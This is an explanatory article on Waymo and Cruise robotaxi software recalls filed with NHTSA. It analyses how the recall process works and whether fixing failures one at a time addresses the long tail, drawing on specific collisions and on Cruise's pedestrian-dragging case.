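# Robotaxi software recalls and whether fixing failures one at a time makes driverless cars reliable

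## What is a robotaxi software recall, and what is the long tail?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with no human driver on board. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving. In the United States, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, have put large numbers of these cars on public roads. When one of the cars does something strange and dangerous, such as entering a flooded road or passing a stopped school bus, the company usually changes the software and files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Each recall targets the behaviour that went wrong. Will enough of these repairs make the cars reliable, or will new failures keep appearing?

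In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a November 2026 article for the car site InsideEVs, Hogan listed some odd things that can happen when a police officer directs traffic by hand and guessed that there were a million more. He expected, perhaps half in jest, that Waymo's cars would learn them "recall by recall", as human drivers learn them over the years. But one of the two recalls that prompted his article gives some reason for doubt, because it concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had recalled its cars over freeway construction zones only five months earlier.

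A fleet could have a lower average rate of serious crashes than human drivers and still keep failing in unusual situations. Waymo says its rate is 95% lower, a figure Rivers (2026) cites alongside the new recalls in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

### How a recall works when the company owns the cars

Under federal law, a manufacturer that finds a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety must report it to NHTSA and fix it. The report is called a Part 573 report because the reporting rules are in Part 573 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A software recall is a Part 573 report about a software defect. For a robotaxi, the recalled product is the ADS, which counts as equipment, so the recall number contains an E, as in 25E-084.

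Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on school buses, is a good example. The four-page report gives the number of vehicles, then describes the defect. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Next is a chronology, from the first known event in September 2025 to December, when Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall. The last main part describes the remedy, or the change that corrects the defect. In this case, it was a software update.

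The form also has a space for the cause of the defect. In its reports on six recalls between February 2024 and July 2026, Waymo left that space empty or marked it "not reported". Readers have to use the defect description and chronology, which are sometimes short, to work out which part of the system failed.

Part 573 gives a manufacturer five working days to report a defect after determining that it affects safety. The five days start from that determination, not from the first crash, so a report can come long after the first crash. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with gates and chains, the earliest in December 2022. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 1 May 2025.

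Such recalls are voluntary, as news reports often say, in the sense that the company decides to recall and NHTSA has not ordered it, but the law still requires the company to file. In *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*, a news report on Cruise's first recall in 2022, NHTSA described the filing as required by law and said it expected the same of every ADS manufacturer with a defect that posed an unreasonable risk. Cruise put it more softly, saying, according to teiss, that NHTSA had "suggested" a recall notice as the right way to make the update public. Waymo's early filings have a similar tone. Waymo held five discussions with NHTSA about two collisions with a towed pickup truck before it submitted its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). It said it was filing "to fulfill relevant notification obligations".

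Filing a recall report brings further duties. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter acknowledging a Waymo recall, NHTSA asks for eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. It also requires an amended Part 573 report, because Waymo had not yet developed a final remedy. In its letter on the gates recall, NHTSA cited the ban on selling a product with a reported defect, or introducing it into interstate commerce, until the manufacturer has remedied it. The ban on sales matters less to Waymo, which had never offered the cars in its first recall for sale, than to an ordinary carmaker with unsold stock.

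In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to the owners, who may or may not bring their cars in. Waymo owns every affected car, so it has no other owners to notify and can update the software in all of them before it files a recall report. It updated the last car 137 days before filing the gates recall and 23 days before filing the school bus recall. The gap was four days for Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which followed a collision with a utility pole.

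The date of a recall therefore does not reliably show when the cars were repaired. NHTSA often receives the formal defect report when the company already considers the matter closed. The cars also usually stay in service, despite what the word "recall" suggests.

When a company has no repair ready, it can use a scope restriction, which keeps the cars out of certain roads, weather or times instead of changing how they drive. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), about flooded roads, describes a scope restriction used as an interim remedy. Waymo imposed it through weather controls and map changes on 20 April 2026, the day of the incident, and continued to work on a final remedy.

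NHTSA can also open its own investigation before or after a recall. When it suspects a defect, it usually starts with a preliminary evaluation. It opened one into Waymo's ADS in May 2024, citing collisions with objects such as gates and chains, and ten days later asked the company for information about seven of those collisions. Waymo reported nine more over the following months, and the gates recall came a year after the evaluation began.

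In a recall query, NHTSA investigates whether the remedy for an earlier recall was adequate. On 6 November 2026 it opened one, RQ26006, into Waymo's school-bus remedy from the year before, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA does not approve remedies in advance, so a recall query is its main formal way to find out that one has failed.

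### The recalls of Waymo and Cruise

Press counts of these recalls differ. WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) called the June 2026 recall Waymo's fourth in 28 months, but NHTSA's files list six for that period, beginning with the recall over the towed pickup in February 2024. Two more in November 2026 brought the total to eight. Cruise filed four recalls. The first was its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072*, which RecallCheck's *NHTSA Campaign 22E072000* dates to August 2022, and the last was its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024). Other companies have also recalled driving software. Pony.ai, a smaller developer, agreed to do so in March 2022.

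| Filed | Company | Recall number | Vehicles | Trigger | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2022 | Cruise | 22E-072 | 80 | Hard braking in a left turn | Software update |
| Apr 2023 | Cruise | 23E-029 | 300 | Collision with an articulated bus | Software update |
| Nov 2023 | Cruise | 23E-086 | 950 | Pedestrian dragged after a collision | Software update |
| Feb 2024 | Waymo | 24E-013 | 444 | Towed pickup truck | Software update |
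| Jun 2024 | Waymo | 24E-049 | 672 | Utility pole | Software and map update |
| Aug 2024 | Cruise | 24E-067 | 1,194 | Unexpected hard braking | Software update |
| May 2025 | Waymo | 25E-034 | 1,212 | Gates and chains | Software update |
| Dec 2025 | Waymo | 25E-084 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | Waymo | 26E-026 | 3,791 | Flooded road | Scope restriction (interim) |
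| Jun 2026 | Waymo | 26E-035 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | Software update and operational changes |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 26E-086 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | Scope restriction (interim) |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo | Filed with 26E-086 | 4,488 | Manual traffic control | Software update |

The vehicle numbers in the table mostly reflect the size of the fleet, not the seriousness of the defects. Cars running the same software share its defects, so a recall normally covers every car capable of driverless operation. Waymo's numbers grew tenfold in under three years mostly because its fleet grew. The June 2026 recall was slightly narrower and covered only cars capable of driverless freeway driving.

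### The parts of an automated driving system

An ADS repeats one cycle many times a second, starting with perception. Software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to work out what is around the car, where each object is and how fast it is moving. Waymo's perception software also assigns objects a "damage score". The utility pole report uses the term without defining it, but the score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that a car brakes for a post but drives over a plastic bag.

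The next step is prediction, forecasting where each of the other road users will be over the next few seconds. Most vehicles move roughly in the direction they face, but a pickup truck being towed backwards and at an angle does not. Waymo's first recall was for software that wrongly predicted the path of a pickup being towed this way.

Planning then selects a path and a speed that fit the forecast, and the car steers, brakes or accelerates to follow them. Cruise had a second, faster planning layer, a safety feature it called the "reflexive planner". In the case behind Cruise's first recall, this layer made the car brake hard in the middle of a left turn across oncoming traffic.

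A detailed map and remote assistance also support the cycle. The company prepares the map in advance, recording lanes, road edges and other things that seldom change. Waymo's map can mark a "hard road edge" between the driveable surface and an object such as a pole. If the mark is missing, the car depends on perception alone to keep clear of the pole or other object. Remote assistance is advice that a distant human gives a driverless car when the car requests it, while the ADS keeps driving. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, lists wider use of remote assistance among its changes, for cars that have already entered such a zone.

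The company also limits where and when the cars may drive, which Waymo calls the approved scope of operation. A scope restriction tightens those limits without changing perception, prediction or planning.

The parts depend on one another, so a flaw in one can show up as bad behaviour in another. Waymo traced one apparent planning problem, in which a car sets off too early beside a school bus, to a new prediction method that had led the ADS to classify the car as being in the bus's way. These systems also rely on trained neural networks for many of their functions, and engineers cannot always trace a mistake to a single line of code. The companies still use this division into parts in their filings, and it is precise enough to compare failures.

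### The long tail, faults and failure classes

Most driving consists of a few common situations, such as following a car or stopping at a light. The long tail is the many other kinds of situation that are each rare but that cars collectively encounter regularly. The name comes from the shape of a graph that plots how often each kind of situation occurs, from the most common to the least. The curve starts high, drops steeply and then stays close to zero for a long way.

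Rare situations matter more to a fleet than to one driver, as some invented but plausible numbers illustrate. Suppose a situation arises once in a million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once every 83 years. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers 200 million miles and encounters it about 200 times a year. If there are a thousand kinds of situation this rare, a car encounters one of them every thousand miles on average. How much fixing them one at a time can achieve depends on how the probability is spread across the rare kinds. The hard case is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the rare kinds together account for a large share of the total probability.

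Most drivers have seen a police officer direct traffic by hand at a junction where the signals have failed. Hogan's questions divide this situation into several cases. The car may lose sight of the officer, the person waving may not be an officer, or the officer may direct the robotaxi onto a highway it isn't permitted to use.

Suppose an ADS obeys an officer's signal only while its cameras can see the officer. This is a fault, a flaw in the system that produces a failure whenever a certain kind of situation occurs, here whenever something blocks the car's view of the officer. A truck might block the view in one incident and a crowd leaving a stadium in another, so the incidents could look quite different in the news. But they would have the same cause, and one change, keeping the last instruction in memory, would prevent all of them. Failures that share a cause in this way form a failure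 class. A car that runs a red light because a passer-by waved it on has also failed at a hand-directed junction, but that failure belongs to a different class, because a better memory for instructions would not have prevented it.

The supposition is close to a real case. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo's manual traffic control recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer.

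How much a repair achieves depends largely on how broad a class of failures it removes. A change that covers every way a car can lose sight of an officer fixes many of the rare failures in the long tail at once. If the change covers only officers hidden by trucks, the car could still fail when a crowd outside a stadium blocks its view.

A recall names a behaviour, and several faults can produce the same behaviour, so the number of recalls is not the number of faults. The gates recall covers 16 collisions, which Waymo attributed to the way its system detected the barrier "or" the way it responded after detecting it. According to the report on construction zones, the cars had failed to recognise the zone "and/or" had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The first would be a flaw in perception and the second a flaw in planning. Even if a company fixes one fault completely, its cars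 will continue the recalled behaviour if another fault also causes it.

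## What failed in Waymo's collisions with a towed pickup, a utility pole and gates?

Waymo's first three recalls cover 19 collisions: two with a towed pickup truck, one with a utility pole, and 16 with gates, chains and similar barriers. None caused an injury. Each recall addressed a failure at a different point in the software, and Waymo's filings on the pickup and the pole are detailed enough to show roughly where.

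### The towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was towing a backward-facing pickup through Phoenix. The truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, which is not allowed, and the pickup was angled so that it partly blocked the lane to the right. A Waymo car without passengers came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second empty Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said both collisions happened at low relative speed.

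The pickup's turned wheels explain its odd angle. A trailer swings out in a turn and then falls back into line behind the vehicle pulling it, because its wheels point straight ahead. But Waymo said the pickup's rearmost axle had "a significant steer angle". This was presumably the front axle, since the pickup was facing backwards. Its turned wheels would have kept pushing the trailing end outwards, so the pickup would have travelled partly sideways throughout the tow.

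In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks for its software's wrong forecast of the pickup's motion. Waymo did not publish the path the software had predicted, but prediction normally relies on both a vehicle's heading and the expectation that a vehicle at an angle to its lane is partway through a manoeuvre that will soon end. The pickup stayed at its angle. If the software predicted that the pickup would swing back behind the tow truck, it would also have predicted that the car's own lane would clear, leaving no reason to brake. Cruise had recalled its software eight months earlier over a collision with an articulated bus, another vehicle whose two halves can point in different directions.

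Waymo started installing a software update nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024. It has not said what the update changed. If Waymo retrained its prediction software on many kinds of unusual towing, the cars could also get better at predicting how towed boats, caravans and broken-down buses move. A special rule for pickups facing backwards would help in far fewer situations.

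No repeat of the collision is known, but this is weak evidence that the remedy works, because Waymo described the situation as exceptionally rare. A possibly related incident happened in Phoenix on 13 May 2024, four months after the last car received the update, when a Waymo car repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists the incident, which is known from a video. The following month, in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked Waymo how its system accounts for normally stationary objects that it detects as moving, and gave objects towed in a trailer as an example.

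The tree incident and the pickup collisions probably had different causes. The pickup was moving in an unusual way for a vehicle, whereas the tree was moving when trees normally don't. Software that predicts that trees will stay still may keep trying to steer around one that is moving ahead of it. A human driver would see the two cases as much the same, because anything on tow goes where the towing vehicle takes it. If Waymo's update had applied that principle to all towed objects, the tree should have caused no trouble, so the update was probably narrower.

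### Why the second car hit the same truck

Two human drivers would be very unlikely to hit the same truck within minutes of each other. Suppose that one driver in a hundred would misjudge a pickup at that angle, and that drivers make mistakes independently. The chance that two in a row hit it is then 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that every car runs the same software, and that there is a 1 in 100 chance that this software misjudges such a pickup. If it does, every car does, so the chance of two collisions in a row is still 1 in 100, and a second collision is likely once the first has happened.

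The calculation is a simplification. The two cars will have approached at slightly different speeds and angles, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many of its cars passed the tow truck safely. But Waymo estimated on the recall form that 100% of the 444 systems had the defect. In a recall over a batch of weak bolts, perhaps a few cars in a hundred have a weak bolt, whereas Waymo's cars all share the faulty software, so whether one fails depends on what it encounters on the road.

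The two collisions are strong evidence that the software would fail when it met such a truck, but both involved the same truck, so they count as only one encounter when estimating how often this happens. Waymo had driven a little over 10 million driverless miles by February 2024, so the rate could have been about one encounter per 10 million miles, or several times higher or lower. At one per 10 million, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year would meet such a truck about 20 times a year and, without a fix, would probably hit something most of those times.

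Shared software also affects how long a danger lasts. The fleet's software did not change between the first collision and the second, or for another nine days. Sharing software helps once a fix exists, because the same fix can then correct every car, which in this case took a little over three weeks.

Two collisions in consecutive months in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, show a shared fault. Waymo's *Report 30270-10863* (2025) describes a car driving east through a gate opening in a parking lot at 9 mph in May 2025 when its underside struck the gate's raised track. Waymo's *Report 30270-11174* (2025) is almost word for word the same, except that the month is June and the speed is 10 mph. Companies have to report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA under a rule called the Standing General Order, but the public copies omit exact dates and addresses. Both cars probably hit the same track, though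 the reports can't confirm it. The second car was going slightly faster than the first, whereas most people who had scraped a car on a gate track would slow down the next time.

### The utility pole

Late in the morning of 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was driving to collect a passenger in Phoenix. Its route went down an alley with wooden poles on both sides. The poles stood at road level, not on a kerb, according to The Robot Report, a robotics news site, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. As the car pulled over, it hit one of the poles at 8 mph. The collision dented the pole, and Waymo's *Report 30270-7794* (2024) shows that a vehicle had to be towed away.

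The car's perception software detected an object where the utility pole stood but gave it a low damage score, as if it were something like a plastic bag.

Waymo listed three other conditions that had to coincide with the low score for a collision to happen. The pole had to be within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driveable surface. It had to lie in the car's intended path, as it might when the car was pulling over. And there had to be nothing else nearby that the car would have steered around anyway.

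These conditions help explain how the fault could have stayed hidden. Most poles stand behind a kerb, and most driving keeps to the middle of a lane, so a car could give thousands of poles the wrong score and never hit one. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, guessed in his blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) that the car would have driven down the centre of the alley without trouble. He thought it hit the pole because it was both pulling over and using a map that showed the space beside the pole as safe.

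Waymo made two changes. A software update, installed between 29 May and 3 June, was meant to improve the response to "pole or pole-like permanent objects". It applies on any street, whatever the map shows, but only to that kind of object. A map update added hard road edges between poles and the driveable surface. A hard edge keeps the car away from anything behind it, but only where Waymo has drawn one, which in this update was beside poles. All 672 affected cars had both changes by 6 June, 16 days after the collision.

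Koopman considered the map change only a workaround. He argued that the map contained no error, because the alley really was driveable from side to side except where a pole stood, and that the wrong score applied to all utility poles everywhere. Waymo said the new edges would make the map meet its own specifications near poles, which implies that the old map did not. Koopman is surely right that the score was the more serious flaw. He attributed the wrong score to a table in which someone had mistakenly marked utility poles as acceptable to hit, but acknowledged that this was speculation. The software might instead calculate a score for each object from its appearance, in which case it might have underrated only some poles.

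He also asked how such a score had passed peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo has not answered publicly. Utility poles are among the most common objects beside American roads, and if the software could underrate them until a car hit one, it may underrate rarer objects too. Waymo did not say that it had rechecked the scores of other objects.

The remedy did not end collisions with poles. In November 2025, a car in a parking lot in Scottsdale, Arizona, was moving back and forth to get around another car when it reversed into a bollard, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-13246* (2025). It, too, was towed from the scene. Waymo's *Report 30270-15670* (2026) describes a car that backed into a pole at 1 mph while dropping off a passenger in Phoenix in June 2026. Both cars were reversing, unlike the one in the alley. The reports do not show that the original fault came back. They give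 no damage scores, and a car's software can correctly classify a pole as harmful to hit and still misjudge its distance from the rear bumper.

### Gates and chains

The collisions behind the third recall had little in common except the kind of object the cars hit. Waymo's *Report 30270-5318* (2023) describes a car that was leaving a San Francisco parking lot in March 2023 when it drove into a chain hung between a road sign and a temporary pole, pulling the sign down. Waymo's *Report 30270-7308* (2024) describes a car in Los Angeles that scraped its right side on an automatic gate in February 2024, after approaching when the gate had begun to close. A single fault may not explain both collisions, because the chain was thin and stationary and the gate was large and moving.

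NHTSA included both collisions when it opened its preliminary evaluation on 13 May 2024. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. Some cars had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles, and others had driven into construction zones or into lanes with oncoming traffic. By 23 May the agency had added nine more incidents, including the utility pole crash of 21 May. NHTSA told Waymo that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

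The agency's second letter, in June, treated gates and chains as traffic control devices where they control traffic on private property. This makes a gate harder to handle than a pole, because besides avoiding the gate, a car has to work out whether it is open, whether it is about to move, and whether it has opened for this car or another.

The 16 collisions took place between 4 December 2022 and 11 December 2024. Waymo said that when the investigation began, its own safety processes had already identified gates and chains as an area for improvement and software updates were in progress. These updates led to a release on 7 November 2024, which reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Waymo later told reporters that its latest, sixth-generation software had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025), but the recall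 report covers a fifth-generation release.

Waymo filed the recall report for these 1,212 cars on 12 May 2025, six months after it first released the new software. It had filed the pole report 20 days after the crash. Waymo gave no reason for the difference, but it said that during that period it and NHTSA had discussed how to evaluate the comparative risk of autonomous vehicles. The two may therefore have disagreed about whether slow collisions with no injuries amounted to a safety defect.

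NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, after 14 months, without further action. It cited the pole and gate recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then it had found 367 reports, including 109 of crashes, one of which caused an injury, the news site CarComplaints reported in *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The two recalls describe 17 collisions, so more than 90 of the 109 crashes are in neither. Some of these may have been other drivers' fault or too minor to matter, but the closure does not show that Waymo had fixed whatever caused them.

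Waymo claimed only that the November release had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting gates and chains, and its cars still hit them. In the month NHTSA closed its investigation, a car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking lot entrance, then drove into it at 2 mph, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-11467* (2025). The car had evidently detected the arm, since it stopped for it, so the failure was in what it did next. In November 2025, a car in Atlanta stopped for a closed gate, then crept forward just as the gate swung open towards it, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-13090* (2025).

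Three other collisions look like a separate class of failure. Waymo's *Report 30270-9561* describes a car waiting at a closed gate arm in Los Angeles in December 2024, while Waymo was still installing the new release. The arm rose for another vehicle, and the Waymo car tried to follow it through. This collision may be the last of the 16. The same thing happened in Atlanta in April 2025, and Waymo's *Report 30270-10561* (2025) says the arm came down on the front of a car that was following another through. Waymo's *Report 30270-15671* (2026) describes a collision in Scottsdale in June 2026, where barrier arms lifted for an SUV and the arms and the Waymo car behind it then collided. Many such gates let one vehicle through at a time. Detecting the arm better won't prevent this mistake if the car treats a raised arm as a sign that the way is clear.

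The reports show that the behaviour the recall was meant to fix continued after the remedy, but there are too few of them to show whether such collisions have become rarer per mile. The fleet has grown several times over since 2024, and some minor contacts since June 2025 may be missing because NHTSA set thresholds that month for the crashes that companies must report.

### Could the pole fix have covered gates and chains?

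Every Waymo car had the pole remedy by 6 June 2024, but the cars were still hitting gates or chains that December. There was little reason to expect the remedy to prevent those collisions. Waymo can draw a hard road edge beside a pole because the pole never moves and no car needs to drive through it. But a car may need to use a gated entrance, and a hard edge there would shut it out even when the gate was open. Chains are put up and taken down, so a map can easily be out of date.

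The software change was more likely to help. Chains are thin and light, and perception may have given them low damage scores too. If so, revising the scores for every kind of obstacle might have prevented some of the collisions with chains. However, Waymo limited its change to permanent, pole-like objects and did not mention damage scores in its report on gates. A better score would have done little to prevent collisions with moving gates, because the cars that followed another vehicle through needed to predict that the arm would come down.

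NHTSA had reason to investigate the collisions with the pole, gates and chains together, since a human driver who hit any of them would have made the same basic mistake. But Waymo was already working on gates and chains before the pole crash and then developed a separate update for poles, which suggests that its engineers thought the collisions had different causes.

In April 2026, a Waymo car in San Francisco encountered a fallen utility line hanging in its lane like a chain. According to Waymo's *Report 30270-14828* (2026), the car slowed down and steered left but still hit the line at 6 mph. Its software had apparently detected the line and classified it as something to avoid, so neither better detection nor a higher damage score would obviously have prevented the collision.

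## What did Cruise's recalls repair?

Cruise's record is shorter than Waymo's. The company took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and GM ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024. But Cruise explained its first two software mistakes in some detail, and a published technical review covers the dragging second by second.

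### The left turn

On 3 June 2022, a Cruise car began an unprotected left turn (across oncoming traffic, without a green arrow). An oncoming vehicle was going about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, as its lane required, and cut into the Cruise car's path. The reflexive planner, the software's fast emergency layer, braked hard to let it through. The vehicle instead went straight and hit the right rear side of the Cruise car. Gizmodo reported that the crash injured two people.

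The prediction relied on the other driver obeying the lane markings. The other car's speed was a reason to doubt the prediction, since few drivers turn right at 40 mph. Cruise called the prediction reasonable, and the police put most of the blame on the other driver. Cruise also said its software had chosen the lesser of two risks. But it said the updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the crash, so a safer option must have existed.

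Cruise first turned off unprotected left turns across the fleet and shrank the area where the cars could drive. It installed new software on all 80 cars on 6 July and then gradually brought the turns back. The update was a routine release that improved prediction "in various ways", so it may have helped in other situations too. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the recall followed at the end of August and that Cruise and NHTSA announced it on 1 September.

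Cruise counted one such crash in 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. If that was the true rate and the update changed nothing, the cars would still have had a 37% chance of completing another 123,560 turns without a repeat. That chance would have fallen to 5% over about 370,000 turns. Cruise's later recall reports don't include a count of turns made after the update, so its confidence in the fix rests on its own analysis of the crash.

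### The articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. The crash damaged the car's front fender and injured nobody. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains how the joint between the bus's two sections led to the car's mistake.

The bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the car. At first the car could see both sections of the bus, and its software recognised that the bus could bend. It therefore predicted the rear section's path from the front's, which is sensible because the rear follows the front. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section completely hid the front, but the software kept predicting that the front would move forward and pull the rear along. When the bus slowed, the rear section was in plain view, but the software still relied on its prediction for the front, and the car braked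 too late.

The software could also have used the joint to infer the front section's motion from the rear's. If the back of a bus is slowing, the front must be slowing too, even when it is hidden from view. A cruder model that treated the whole bus as one rigid box would probably have made the car brake in time.

Cruise called the case "exceptionally rare", and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) lists three conditions that had to coincide. The car had to see both sections of the bus at first, the rear section then had to hide the front completely from the car, and the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds. Cruise's cars met buses like this every day and had driven more than a million driverless miles without another such collision. In simulation, Cruise found that a crash was extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions.

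The million miles make the fault look rarer than the evidence warrants, because miles driven before Cruise introduced it could not have revealed it. Cruise did so in a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The bus had also done nothing unusual, and Cruise itself described the bus's behaviour as reasonable and predictable.

Cruise had updated all 300 cars by 25 March, two days after the crash. It said its tests showed that the problem would not recur and that the update would improve driving near articulated vehicles in general. It did not say whether it had corrected the broader mistake of letting a prediction about something hidden outweigh a measurement of something visible. The same mistake could also cause problems behind a lorry and trailer.

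Cruise expected such recalls to become "commonplace" and counted fleet-wide updates as an advantage over human drivers.

### The pedestrian

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were crossing Market Street in San Francisco side by side. A pedestrian was walking across the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her briefly on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped.

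A twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, before its final stop. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed these events from the car's data. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's review together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators.

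After a collision, Cruise's software chose between stopping where it was and pulling over out of traffic, depending partly on where on the car the impact had occurred. It determined this from tracking data recorded just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so low and so close that the lidar sensors used for this detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact. It ranked this as less severe than a frontal one, so it chose to pull over.

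The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where a car is supposed to pull over. But Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software rejected the position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still despite the software's error about the impact.

A side camera on the car showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. As the car dragged her, her body resisted its motion, and after a few seconds the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. The software treated the mismatch as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car, without ever recognising that a person was underneath.

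Recognising her as a person would not by itself have prevented the dragging. The software had trouble classifying her in the last second before impact, but Exponent found that this had no effect on what the car did next. After a collision, the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, but it did not have her position.

### What the remedy changed

The recall concerned a collision detection subsystem that Cruise had used in driverless cars since October 2021. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), an update to this subsystem would have kept the car still on 2 October. Cruise did not describe the change further. It may have stopped the cars from moving after any contact with a possible pedestrian, which would address a large class of failures, or it may only have corrected the estimated position of people lying in front of the car, which would address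 a much smaller class. The recall report does not mention the map error.

Cruise estimated that the old software could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision by then was about 5% to 40%. Cruise may have been unlucky, or the true rate may have been higher than it estimated.

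Either way, Cruise could not have tested the remedy by waiting to see whether the failure happened again. To be 95% confident that the failure rate had fallen, it would have had to drive about three times the expected interval between failures, or 30 million to 300 million miles, without a repeat. Cruise installed the update only on test cars with a human safety driver, who could interrupt such a failure. It promised to update its driverless cars before returning them to service, but those cars never returned.

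The update also addressed only the last part of what went wrong. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) identified several earlier failures from Exponent's data. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian already indicated a possible collision, but the software compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own route, not with each other.

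Exponent was more lenient about the first impact, concluding that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it either. The claim about human drivers is plausible, since they typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. But the claim about the software is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact. That was when the pedestrian landed in the lane, so software that waited until then would have had to react instantly. However, the Nissan had hit her two seconds earlier, in view of the car's cameras. The car did not send a brake command until a quarter of a second before impact.

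Koopman also objected to the car moving again without human advice. Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. A short wait would have prevented the dragging, even if the software had been no better at locating a person under the car. He suggested that criticism of Cruise for blocking streets with stopped cars may have encouraged the company to design cars that moved on quickly. If so, a remedy that made the cars stay stopped more often would have caused some of those blockages again.

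### The permit suspension

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, nine days before the company submitted its recall report. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two separate grounds: the DMV had decided that the cars were not safe for public use, and it said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

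The second ground concerned a meeting on 3 October, the day after the crash. The DMV said that Cruise's video ended when the car first stopped, that Cruise did not mention any further movement, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed Cruise's staff and contractors but no regulators, concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the full 45-second video but that a poor internet connection had interfered. It found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials and that nobody described it aloud to the DMV, but it did not find that the employees had meant to mislead anyone. On either account, Cruise did not make sure that the DMV knew about the dragging.

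No software update could have settled that complaint. Before Cruise could carry passengers again, the DMV required it to correct the deficiencies behind the suspension, which included both its cars' behaviour and its handling of regulators. Koopman thought the failure to disclose the dragging was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. The company stopped driverless operations in every city on 26 October. Its chief executive resigned, and in December it cut 24% of its staff.

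### Hard braking

Cruise filed its last recall in August 2024, when it had no driverless cars in service. The case had begun in December 2022, when NHTSA opened an investigation into three collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard and another road user hit it from behind. All three cars had a safety driver on board. Cruise eventually identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related.

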